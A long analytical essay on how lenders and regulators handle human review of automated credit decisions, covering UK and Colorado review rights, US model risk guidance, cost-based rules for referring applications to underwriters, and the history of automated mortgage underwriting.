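In *Mind the Gap*, Sargeant, a research fellow in law at Cambridge, argues that the change removes a critical protection for people seeking credit. The first objection is to the phrase "meaningful human involvement". Because it is undefined, firms have an incentive to add a token reviewer and then claim that the decision was not solely automated. The government may clarify the phrase later through secondary legislation. Until it does, refused applicants may have to argue about how much the reviewer really did before they can use the safeguards.

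The word "solely" in the old Article 22 had a similar weakness. "Meaningful" could help applicants in one way, because a reviewer who just clicks through refusals is hard to describe as meaningfully involved. But the EU's directive avoids this argument.

Sargeant's second criticism is that the strongest protection now depends on the type of data. A lender that doesn't record ethnic origin can still discriminate by using, for example, postcodes closely linked to ethnicity. The government conceded that the reforms were likely to increase automated decision-making of this kind and could lead to discrimination, particularly by private organisations. It judged the risk justifiable for the sake of the country's economic wellbeing. Discrimination law still applies to such a lender, but an applicant who doesn't know why she was refused will struggle to use it.

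The last criticism is that Article 22C may give people only general information about the process when they need to know what happened in their own case. Sargeant points out that British consumers are generally not entitled to reasons for a refusal. She proposes a right to reasons for every adverse credit decision, whether a person, a computer or both made it. American lenders already have to send notices with similar information.

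Her proposal would reduce the incentive to add a token reviewer, because the lender would have to give the applicant its reasons with or without one. But it would not require anyone to reconsider the decision. The nurse needs to know the reason so she can find her mistake, and then she needs an underwriter who can correct it.

Sargeant may overstate how much the end of the general prohibition matters for credit. The old contract exception already let lenders automate some refusals, with much the same safeguards. For most applicants, the quality of the explanation and the review probably matters more than whether the law prohibits or permits automation by default.

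### Colorado's definition of a meaningful review

Colorado has the most detailed definition of what a reviewer must do. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's 2024 law on AI and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It covers lending and other fields such as housing, employment and education.

The act applies when an automated output, such as a score, is more than a minimal factor in a decision and affects its outcome, even if a person makes the decision. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, stresses that there is no general exception for companies that have a person review each output. The same test applies to lenders.

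The right to review arises after an adverse outcome, which includes a refusal and also terms that are materially worse than similar consumers receive and likely to restrict access to the service. An applicant who gets a loan at a very high interest rate may therefore qualify. Within 30 days of the decision, the lender must describe the decision and the automated system's role in plain language and explain how to request a review. A notice the lender already sends under federal credit law can suffice if it also meets the state's requirements.

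Under the act, the reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must also:

- consider relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the review;
- not default to the system's output; and
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations, types of data and principal factors.

This is close to what supporters of human refusals want from every reviewer, but in Colorado the applicant has to ask for it, and the lender has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

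### When a lender may decline to review

The legislature left the attorney general to define that condition. According to National Law Review (2026), the Colorado Department of Law adopted its rules on 19 November 2026. The factors include potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence. The rules also define financial services to include loan servicing and debt collection, so the right can matter long after the lender has approved the loan.

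Because the burden of proof is on the lender, the hypothetical lender could hardly show that spending €18,750 on 125 appeals was unreasonable. If its 6,000 automatically approved borrowers default at an average rate of 4%, each month's loans earn it about €1.6 million. A credit union with one underwriter and a few small loans would have a better argument. The condition could therefore leave applicants with weaker rights at small lenders, even when a refusal harms them just as much.

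The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which was later revised, listed seven factors for judging whether a review was reasonable. They included cost, staffing, the type of review, the reversibility of the outcome and how much the available evidence could add. No single factor was decisive, but the draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need, such as housing.

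The August draft also included a credit example. A shop's automated system refuses a customer a store card, and she asks for a review. The reviewer confirms that the system worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, then upholds the refusal. The reviewer doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence.

That would be a sensible way to handle a minor refusal based on accurate data, but it could fail the man with the severance payment, because the bank's system worked as designed in his case too. He would have needed a different part of the draft, which would probably require a reviewer who sees signs of an atypical case to consider further evidence from the applicant. His result would depend on whether he explained his situation well enough for the reviewer to choose the right kind of check.

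The draft went further than the EU's Article 18 on how to carry out a review. The reviewer was not to be the original decision-maker or, where feasible, one of that person's subordinates, and she could not use automated decision-making technology to help her. The company had 45 days to finish and had to give reasons specific to the evidence. It also had to record the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available to her and her written justification. An auditor could use these records to check whether the reviewer had considered the evidence or just clicked through the case.

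Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at a public hearing on 26 October disagreed about how to recognise a meaningful review, including whether to look at the review's independence and quality or at whether the reviewer changed the outcome. The August draft had treated a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. This is a poor test for credit, because a reviewer who carefully upholds a correct refusal has done her job, while one who reverses decisions to prove her independence may put people into debt.

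### Objections from business and the lawsuit in Colorado

Lenders also objected to the timetable. AFSA (2026), an American trade association for consumer lenders, warned in September that companies might have two months or less to comply after the rules were settled. It said a review function would need qualified reviewers, training, access to evidence and record-keeping. AFSA is an interested party, but its list fairly describes what a serious appeal process requires. A lender that had already built the combined design would have most of it in place.

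In its cover letter to the October draft, the department offered to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a promise wouldn't bind the attorney general later. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, a grace period or staggered deadlines.

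The act already gives companies some protection. If the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, he must send it a notice and allow 60 days before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Only he can enforce these duties, because the act gives consumers no new right to sue. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the department to implement the act in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming it would need less than half an additional full-time post.

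For now, a court order also prevents the attorney general from enforcing the act. The AI company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), a law firm's note of 27 November, xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the act. Counted from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December. Under the order, the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, though xAI may decide not to file one. In January, lenders in Colorado will have a duty to review contested refusals, but if the case is still open, the attorney general, the only official who can enforce that duty, will have to wait.

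## The case for overseeing the system instead of each decision

Colorado's right to review, like the EU's and the UK's, helps only applicants who object. Some people therefore want lenders to spend most of their staff time on the rules, data and score behind all their decisions. Specialists would test the system before the lender uses it, monitor the results and fix the system when something goes wrong. A fix also helps applicants who would never have complained.

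Suppose the hypothetical lender updates its software, and the new version reads weekly wages as monthly wages. An applicant who earns €600 a week now appears to earn €600 a month, which is below the lender's monthly minimum of €1,000, so the software rejects her application. If the error affects 300 creditworthy applicants a month and 5% of them appeal, underwriters correct 15 refusals and the other 285 applicants go without a loan.

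A reviewer who opened one of those files might not notice anything odd, because €600 a month is an ordinary income for a part-time worker. The fault is much easier to see across many files. Suppose 500 applicants a month are paid weekly, and the lender refused 125 of them before the update and 425 after it. An analyst who compares refusals by type of pay will see the jump in the first monthly report. She could have prevented it by testing the new software on last month's applications before the lender switched over.

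The analyst's comparison works even if nobody appeals. A careful head of credit might also trace the fault from the 15 successful appeals, but only if enough people appealed and underwriters recorded the cause each time.

System checks are also cheap at high volume. At €150 for half a day's work, three specialists cost €18,000 a month, about a quarter of the €75,000 the lender would pay for quick reviews of all its automated refusals. If applications grew tenfold, those reviews would cost €750,000 a month, but the specialists would still have one score and one set of rules to test.

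### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

American bank supervisors have set out a detailed version of this approach in their guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the original guidance, SR 11-7, in 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

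The law firm Davis Polk (2026) writes that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, and that many people found it too prescriptive. The new guidance describes sound practice and lets each bank adapt it to its own risks.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn data into quantitative estimates. The hypothetical lender's score fits this definition. Even a simple scorecard probably does, because somebody used statistics to set the points for each answer.

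### How much oversight a score needs

Under SR 26-2, the more material a model is, the more rigorously a bank should oversee it. Materiality depends on the model's exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and the bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Assessing purpose takes judgment, and models used to manage financial risk or meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier than others.

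The hypothetical lender's score is highly material on both counts. It settles up to 8,500 of the 10,000 monthly applications without staff, and the automated approvals earn about €1.6 million a month. Its purpose is to control losses from default. By contrast, the lender might class a model that predicts calls to its helpline as immaterial. It could then just list that model, monitor its performance and watch for changes in how staff use it.

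A model also has inherent risk, which comes from its assumptions, its complexity and the quality and limits of its data. If the lender replaced a ten-question scorecard with a machine learning model that used 500 pieces of data, the score would be as material as before, but its inherent risk would rise. Overall model risk depends on both inherent risk and materiality.

A good model can still be risky if the bank misuses it. Suppose the lender built its score from small personal loans and then started using it for €60,000 loans secured on homes. The score might rank the new applicants badly even though the model hadn't changed. The guidance recommends further analysis before a bank extends a model in this way.

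Banks should also consider how their models depend on each other. If a bank's scoring model and fraud check both use the same credit bureau file, one bad delivery of data can distort both, and comparing their results will not reveal the error.

### Testing the score before and after use

A bank normally starts validating a model, which means checking whether it performs as expected, before first using it. If an urgent need forces the bank to use the model sooner, it can limit that use or watch the model more closely until validation is complete.

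One part of validation is checking conceptual soundness, which means examining why the developers chose their data, assumptions and method. Reviewers might ask whether a score built from the records of salaried employees suits the self-employed, or what happens to someone whose income arrives as a lump sum. If someone had asked about lump sums when reviewing the German bank's system, the bank could have discovered the severance problem before the man applied. If a model is too complicated for reviewers to judge its theory directly, they can use tools that show which data influence its results, or compare it with another model.

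Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. The hypothetical lender might expect 4% of its 6,000 automatically approved borrowers, or 240, to default. If that estimate is right and borrowers default independently of each other, the total will fall between about 210 and 270 in 95 months out of 100. A total of 330 would be a serious warning. The 90 extra defaults would cost the lender €306,000 in losses and missed earnings.

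The analyst still has to find out why. If a large local employer closes, borrowers don't default independently, and the score may have been reasonable when the lender used it. She also has to wait months for the defaults to appear, and she learns nothing about repayment from the 2,500 applicants the computer refused.

Ongoing monitoring can give a lender earlier warning that changes in products, customers, data or the market have affected the model. If the share of applicants with a risk below 10% rises from 60% to 70% in a month, the lender can investigate before any new borrower misses a payment. The cause might be a successful advert aimed at safer customers, or a data feed that has stopped reporting missed payments. Depending on the cause, the lender can adjust the score's output, recalibrate the score or build a new one.

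The same methods apply to scores that a bank buys. The seller may keep the code, data or method secret, but the bank should still learn how the score works and check how well it performs. The German bank that refused OQ a loan probably couldn't have explained her score, but it could have compared Schufa scores with its own borrowers' repayment records. An advantage of overseeing the system is that testing a secret score across many loans is easier than explaining it to one applicant.

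### Effective challenge and internal audit

Tests achieve little if the manager responsible for the score can ignore them. The guidance therefore calls for "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and get it changed where necessary. They need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the organisation to make someone act.

Suppose an analyst finds that the score overstates the risk of self-employed applicants. If the head of credit built the score, decides the analyst's bonus and can ignore her report, the lender has expertise but no effective challenge. The reviewer of a single refusal needs similar independence and authority, but the analyst's authority is harder for a manager to accept because she must be able to change a rule that affects thousands of people.

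SR 26-2 does not require a separate validation department, because its standard for validation is rigour, not organisational structure. This makes sense for a bank with few specialists, but it also makes it easier for a bank to present a friendly conversation between colleagues as a challenge to a model.

Internal audit checks whether the people responsible for model risk are doing their jobs properly, which is different from auditing loan files. Internal auditors generally don't build or validate models. If the lender's monthly report showed 330 defaults where the score had predicted 240, an internal auditor would ask who read the report, what they concluded and whether they changed anything.

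### Losses that the guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples mostly concern the bank. Some wrongful refusals hardly count under that definition. If a fault in the score makes the hypothetical lender refuse 100 people whose default risk is at its break-even point of just under 12%, the lender loses almost nothing, although about 88 of them would have repaid.

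The bank can't ignore applicants altogether, because a score that discriminates may break the law and lead to fines or compensation. But harm to an applicant counts only if it costs the bank money. Michigan's financial regulator took a different approach in a January 2026 bulletin. It expects firms to design AI systems to mitigate the risk of "Adverse Consumer Outcomes", according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026).

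The April guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If the hypothetical lender were an American bank that lent an average of €10,000 for three years and approved every referral, its loans would still total less than €3 billion. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says the guidance generally doesn't apply to banks of that size unless they have significant exposure to model risk. A lender that decides most applications by score might fall under that exception, but it would largely be up to the lender to decide whether it did.

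Supervisors had already started to relax their expectations of smaller banks. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025), the OCC said in October 2025 that it would no longer criticise a community bank solely for how often or how widely it validated its models.

There are good reasons to ask less of small lenders. A credit union with 200 applications a month would pay €90 per application for the three specialists. It would also have too few loans for reliable statistics. If it makes 100 loans with an estimated risk of 8% and 12 borrowers default, the score may underestimate the risk, or the credit union may have been unlucky. Even if the estimate were correct, 12 or more borrowers would default about one time in ten. Small lenders may therefore learn more from reading individual files than large ones do.

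Even for the largest banks, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and failing to follow it does not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. Under a footnote, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk results in a violation of law or unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds that nobody has validated a bank's score would therefore have to show more than the missing validation to justify criticism.

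### A lender that sorts applications by rules

The definition of a model creates a more basic problem for credit. SR 26-2 excludes deterministic rule-based processes, which always give the same answer to the same data, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underlies their design or use. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions on its own.

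The table applies these exclusions to a lender large enough for the guidance to be relevant.

| Part of the process | Within SR 26-2? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A statistical credit score | Yes | It uses statistics to estimate risk |
| A minimum age of 18 | No | It is a fixed condition with no estimate |
| A minimum income chosen by a manager's instinct | Probably not | No theory underlies the figure |
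| A minimum income chosen from past default rates | Arguably | Statistics underlie the figure |
| A generative AI tool that reads payslips | No | The guidance excludes generative AI |

Two identical income rules can therefore fall on different sides of the line because somebody chose their thresholds in different ways years ago, even though a refused applicant would see no difference between them.

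In the weekly-wage fault, the computer refuses the 300 applicants under the minimum-income rule, before it calculates a score. If a manager picked the €1,000 minimum by instinct, that rule probably isn't a model, and the lender could fully validate its score without finding the fault. Similarly, a German bank could test the Schufa score thoroughly and still miss the if-then rule that turns an unusual income into a red light.

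A footnote to SR 26-2 leaves banks to choose suitable controls for such systems through their ordinary risk management. A lender that relies on rules would be sensible to treat each rule as if it were a model. It can record who owns the rule and why it exists, test it whenever the software changes, and count the refusals it causes each month.

If the lender also has a score, it can estimate the risk of everyone a rule refuses. Suppose a rule excludes anyone who has moved house in the past six months, and the 200 applicants it turns away each month have an average estimated risk of 6%. The score can't prove that they would have repaid, but the head of credit should have to explain why the lender refuses people it would otherwise approve automatically.

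### What supervisors have done since April

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The request was still only a plan in June, when CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending. In a separate exercise, the FDIC has since sought comments on its IT examinations, including how they should deal with new technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

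State supervisors published their own examination framework on 16 September. These supervisors matter a great deal for smaller lenders because state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The framework also covers lenders that aren't banks, with supplements on model risk, outside suppliers and consumer protection, according to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026). It creates no new legal duties, and each state decides how far to use it. National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* (2026) reports that Alabama plans to use the framework in bank examinations from 2027.

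The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title refers to AI in general, which the US government has called "super intelligence" since an executive order this autumn. In the framework itself, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, whatever the technology. Its example is a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

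Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors, including the consequences of a decision, its reversibility and the system's autonomy, for sorting uses of AI into four tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the highest tier and places AI-assisted underwriting one tier below.

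This is closer to risk-proportionate oversight than the April guidance, because it starts from the possible consequences of a mistake. But it creates no new requirements, and the OCC intends it mainly for generative and agentic AI. Ordinary statistical scores stay under SR 26-2. A simple set of if-then rules that refuses credit may fall outside the April guidance and also not be the kind of system the OCC had in mind in November.

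### The applicant whom a good average fails

A lender can do everything SR 26-2 recommends and still wrong an individual. If 50 of its 120,000 applicants a year are like the man with the severance payment, mistakes about them will barely change any average. Validators set thresholds for acceptable performance, so they expect some errors. Those who want a person to review individual cases argue that the lender owes the man a correct decision on his own facts, and that good decisions about others can't make up for a bad one about him.

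Supporters of system oversight can reply that it can look at more than averages. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring under the OCC's framework may also cover rare events that could cause serious harm. The lender could search its refusals for people with large savings and no recorded income, and would probably find the man among them.

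A correction can also reach people whom the lender has already refused. If the weekly-wage fault lasted six months, it would cause 1,800 wrongful refusals, and only 90 of those applicants would have appealed. The lender could rerun the old applications and contact all 1,800, provided it had kept the original data and knew which software version made each decision. According to Legal 500, the OCC's framework describes a similar remedy for AI failures, in which a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that the work is complete.

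That answers the objection for mistakes that follow a pattern, although a letter six months later may come too late for someone who needed a car to start a job. It doesn't address one-off mistakes. If a credit bureau confuses an applicant with someone of the same name, the lender's statistics may never show the error, and the applicant is the person most likely to notice it.

The lender may also have little reason to look for some faults. It would gain 300 good customers and about €120,000 a month from finding the weekly-wage error, but almost nothing from finding that it had wrongly refused people on whom it would only have broken even. Since SR 26-2 isn't enforceable, those applicants would depend on the lender's goodwill or on their own right to challenge the refusal.

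A lender should not close its appeals desk to pay for more analysts. Closing it would leave applicants affected by one-off mistakes without a remedy, and the analysts would lose complaints that can reveal faults they hadn't thought to test for.

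## Which applications should go to a person

A lender that employs analysts and keeps its appeals desk still has to choose which applications an underwriter sees before the decision. The hypothetical lender refers every applicant whose estimated default risk is between 10% and 25% to an underwriter. It sets those limits by comparing the cost of a review with the money a reviewer can save, and small changes in the assumptions change the limits a lot.

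### The reject option

The theory comes from research on machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when such a machine should decline to classify something and leave it to somebody else. Researchers call this the reject option, a confusing name in lending, where "reject" normally means turning down an applicant.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two possible answers. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and leaving a case undecided has a loss of 0.2, the machine should decide only when it is more than 80% sure of an answer. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general version, in which the machine passes a case on once the expected loss from its own answer reaches the loss from passing it on.

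The hypothetical lender can apply this version directly. If it approves someone with a default risk of *p*, it expects to lose €3,000 × *p* through default, and if it refuses her, it expects to miss out on €400 × (1 − *p*). The two amounts are equal when *p* is 400/3,400, or about 11.8%, so a lender with no reviewers should approve below that point and refuse above it. If a €30 review were always right, the lender should review everyone with a risk between 1% and 92.5%, which would be nearly all its applicants.

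### How good the reviewer has to be

No reviewer is always right. Let *r* be the share of the value of perfect information that she captures. It would be 100% if she could foresee every default, and zero if her decisions were worth no more to the lender than the computer's. Below the break-even point, a review pays if

3,000 × *r* × *p* > 30

and above it, a review pays if

400 × *r* × (1 − *p*) > 30.

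If *r* is 10%, the first condition holds for risks above 10% and the second for risks below 25%, so the lender's referral band is 10% to 25%.

An *r* of 10% is a higher standard than it sounds. Among 100 applicants with a 25% risk of default, all of whom the computer would refuse, 75 would repay and earn the lender €30,000, so the reviewer has to gain €3,000 to cover the cost of 100 reviews. She could do this by approving 15 applicants who repay and one who defaults. She would then have picked out a group with a default rate of about 6% from one with a rate of 25%.

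At the lower end of the band, the reviewer has to pick out the applicants who will default. Among 100 applicants with a 10% risk, ten will default and cost the lender €30,000. If she turns away three of those ten and 15 of the 90 good customers, the lender saves €9,000 and loses €6,000, for a net saving of €3,000. The lender would break even after paying for the reviews, but the 15 good customers she turned away would have been better off without a human review.

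If *r* is only 5%, no review is worth its €30 cost at any level of risk. The minimum *r* is about 8.5%, because a review is worth most at the break-even point, where perfect information is worth €353, and 8.5% of that is about €30.

Even when *r* is 10%, the lender gains little from its underwriters. A review returns at most about €35, so the 1,500 monthly referrals, which cost €45,000, make a profit of no more than about €8,000. A lender that slightly overestimates its underwriters' skill could lose money on every referral. It has to measure that skill from their decisions, because the formula can't determine it.

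### Whose losses set the band

The band for human review ends at a 25% risk of default, but most applicants just above that would repay. The computer refuses them without review because a customer who repays is worth only €400 to the lender, and the calculation leaves out what applicants lose by going without the loan.

Suppose each wrongful refusal of a creditworthy person costs her €200, perhaps because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. If the lender counts that loss as its own, finding a good customer among the refusals is worth €600. It is then worth reviewing applications above the break-even point up to a risk of 50%. The table shows how the band changes with the losses the lender counts and the skill of its reviewers, if each review costs €30.

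| Whose losses count | Share of value the reviewer captures | Referral band |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's | 5% | None |
| The lender's | 10% | 10% to 25% |
| The lender's | 20% | 5% to 62.5% |
| The lender's, plus €200 for each creditworthy person refused | 10% | 10% to 50% |
| As above, plus €1,000 for each borrower who defaults | 10% | 7.5% to 50% |

The last row includes the harm that default does to borrowers. Including this harm brings more would-be approvals into the band, because a reviewer can protect people from loans they can't repay.

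A lender won't choose the wider bands for its own benefit, because reviewing an applicant with a risk of 40% costs it €30 and returns €24. If 1,500 of the 2,500 automated refusals had a risk below 50%, reviewing them would double the monthly bill to €90,000. Anyone who wants those applicants to have a review has to require the lender to provide it or make wrongful refusals more expensive for the lender.

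Counting the €200 also raises the break-even point from 11.8% to 16.7%. Approving an applicant with a 14% risk of default loses the lender €76 on average, but it is worth €96 once the lender counts her loss from a refusal. Changing the cut-off would therefore address her case better than sending it to a reviewer.

### Learning when to defer

Chow's rule depends on how doubtful the machine's answer is. A newer field, learning to defer, also considers how good the person's answer is likely to be. According to *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced a framework in 2018 that compares the model's confidence with the person's and gives the person the cases where they are likely to be more accurate.

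This can change which applications go to staff. Suppose an underwriter reads self-employed applicants' accounts well and captures 15% of the available value when she reviews them, but only 5% when she reviews salaried applicants. She should review a self-employed applicant with a risk of 8%, because that review is worth €36, but not a salaried applicant with a risk of 12%. The salaried applicant is closer to the break-even point, but reviewing his application is worth less than €18.

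The method learns from past cases in which researchers know both the human's answer and the right one. Selective labels make it difficult to apply to credit, because a lender sees whether applicants repay only if it approved their loans. It could find out that an underwriter approves good borrowers without learning how many other good borrowers she turned away.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses a related problem for systems based on large language models. The system learns while running, from human feedback that arrives late and covers only the cases it deferred to a person. The study also assumes that experts have limited time, so the penalty for deferring a case depends on how busy they are.

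If the hypothetical lender's underwriters can complete only 1,000 reviews in a month when 1,500 applications fall inside the band, each review also takes a place from another applicant. Valuing that place at just €3 narrows the band to between 11% and 17.5%. A lender that can't hire more underwriters should narrow the band in this way, since the usual alternative is to shorten every review. Hiring may be difficult. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) lists shortages of skilled workers among the pressures on German credit decisions.

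Tired reviewers also make worse decisions. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as rising while she learns the task and then falling as she tires. Its system, FALCON, gives hard cases to an expert while she is fresh and handles them itself when she is exhausted. The paper tests such methods on simulated human performance, so it offers little evidence about real underwriters.

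A lender that took cases back from an underwriter would treat applicants unfairly. If the underwriter's *r* falls from 10% to 8% during the afternoon, her reviews are no longer worthwhile, and an applicant with a risk of 15% who would have had a human decision at 10 a.m. would get an automated refusal at 4 p.m. The lender should hold the application until the next morning, unless the applicant needs an answer that day.

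### Approve or refer in American mortgages

American mortgage lenders have sorted applications in this way since the 1990s. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) describes how underwriters had until then judged most applications by hand, following guidelines from lenders and from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy many American mortgages from lenders. Whenever many homeowners refinanced at once, lenders had to find more underwriters quickly.

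Countrywide, a large lender, started building an automated system after one such shortage and introduced it in 1993. Its developers wrote the rules by watching expert underwriters at work. Freddie Mac instead based its system, Loan Prospector, on statistics from past loans and released it to the public in 1995. For most ordinary mortgages, Loan Prospector returned either "accept" or "caution". A loan marked "caution" could still qualify, but only after an underwriter assessed it by hand. For mortgages with government backing, the two answers were "accept" and "refer".

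Neither system answer was a refusal, perhaps partly because mortgages are large. If the hypothetical lender's loans, profits and losses were ten times as large, a thorough €150 review by someone who captures only 10% of the value would cover its cost at default risks between 5% and 62.5%. On the lender's usual small loans, the same review would have to capture at least 42.5% of the value to cover its cost. A large loan can therefore justify a review at a level of risk where a small loan would clearly be approved.

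Loan Prospector also changed who could borrow and how much. Manual guidelines typically limited monthly debt payments to 36% of income, with some discretion. The new system reportedly accepted ratios as high as 72%, at first mainly for applicants with offsetting strengths such as a large deposit. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) reports that under manual underwriting, any major negative often led to rejection.

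Fannie Mae's rival system, Desktop Underwriter, at first mostly applied the old manual guidelines by computer, so Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could compare lenders that adopted new rules with lenders that adopted only new software. Within the same postcode and income group, the share of loans above 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about two percentage points more at the lenders with the new rules, from an average of 22%. In a separate comparison with similar lenders that had adopted neither system early, automation shortened the time from application to completion by only about four days.

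The software's rules therefore mattered much more than the time it saved. But larger loans don't necessarily reflect better decisions. House prices also rose faster where more lenders had adopted Loan Prospector early, so some of the extra credit went into higher prices.

Lenders used one of the two companies' systems for around two-thirds of new American mortgages in 2023. When Desktop Underwriter returns "Refer with Caution", Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution* (2019) tells the lender to check the data it entered and the credit report, and to look for relevant facts outside the data, such as an exceptional reason for past arrears. The lender can then correct the file and resubmit it. If the result stays the same, an underwriter may assess the loan by hand, where the loan type allows it.

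When Fannie Mae updated the system in March 2026, applications that had started under the previous version stayed on it when resubmitted, according to its *In Case You Missed It 2026* (2026). A lender that corrected an income figure could therefore see the effect of the correction separately from any effect of the new version.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures mortgages, has its own scorecard, TOTAL. HUD, the housing department that includes the FHA, explains in its guide *TOTAL Scorecard* that "accept" generally means the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, while "refer" means an authorised underwriter must assess it. The lender may not accept or deny a loan on the scorecard's result alone. According to FHA training material, a lender must also downgrade an "accept" to manual underwriting if the file contains information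 the scorecard can't evaluate.

### When the estimated risk is not enough

The FHA's downgrade rule points to a weakness in the referral band, which treats all applicants with the same estimated risk alike. A reviewer may add nothing when the file is complete and accurate, but may capture half of the available value when one phone call would settle the case. If *r* is 50%, a review is worth its cost at any estimated risk between 2% and 85%. A lender therefore needs rules that refer some applications regardless of their score.

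Applications with contradictory documents are the easiest case. If a payslip shows €2,900 a month and the bank statement shows €1,900 coming in, an underwriter can ask the applicant or her employer about the difference. Desktop Underwriter displays warnings about inconsistencies and about unusually frequent resubmissions, which may mean someone is manipulating the data. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* stresses that these warnings don't change the recommendation and that the lack of a warning doesn't mean Fannie Mae has accepted the data, so the lender still has to investigate.

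Some applicants have a thin credit file, meaning too few past debts for a reliable score. Fannie Mae's *Eligibility Requirements for Loans with Nontraditional Credit* (2025) requires the lender to confirm that it ordered the credit report under the right name and Social Security number before treating a mortgage applicant as having no credit history. More data may then make a referral unnecessary. Fannie Mae's *Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) describes how its automated underwriting system can use a year of rent payments or bank transactions to improve the assessment of certain applicants.

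Applicants who differ from past borrowers are harder to spot, because the score looks just as precise for them as for anyone else. Suppose the lender has lent to only 20 people like a new applicant, and one of them defaulted. The estimated risk is 5%, but the true risk could plausibly be from under 1% to about 25%. The lender can refer applicants who resemble few past borrowers to an underwriter, though an underwriter who has never seen such a case may not do much better than the score.

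The score may also be overconfident for a large group. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Fumera and colleagues found the rule performed poorly when the estimates were significantly wrong. If applicants with an estimated risk of 4% actually default at a rate of 12%, the computer approves all of them, even though review is worth most for this group. A referral rule can't pick them out, because nothing in their files looks doubtful. The lender has to correct the score, and could widen the referral band while it gathers repayment data on a new score.

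Applicants who show signs of vulnerability may need a person's attention even if they are very likely to repay. For example, a widow might apply for €15,000 a few days after her husband's death, at the insistence of a relative who fills in the form. Her excellent record gives her an estimated risk of 3%, so the referral band would not send her application to an underwriter. A lender could refer applications in which the customer mentions a bereavement or somebody else appears to be in control. It should be more careful about referring everyone who receives disability benefits, because that would delay many people who need no help and could involve sensitive health data.

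### How referral rules go wrong

Together, these rules can overwhelm the staff, even if each seems reasonable alone. If the lender adds five rules and each flags a different 4% of applications, staff will get 2,000 more referrals a month, more than the whole band produces now. Before adding a rule, the head of credit should count how many past applications it would have flagged and how many of those decisions an underwriter would have changed.

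The order of the rules also matters. Decline rules usually run before referral rules, so if the lender has a minimum income, the computer will reject the man with the severance payment for having no income before it reaches the rule that refers applicants with recent lump sums. To refer him to a person, the lender has to run the lump-sum rule first or make an exception to the minimum.

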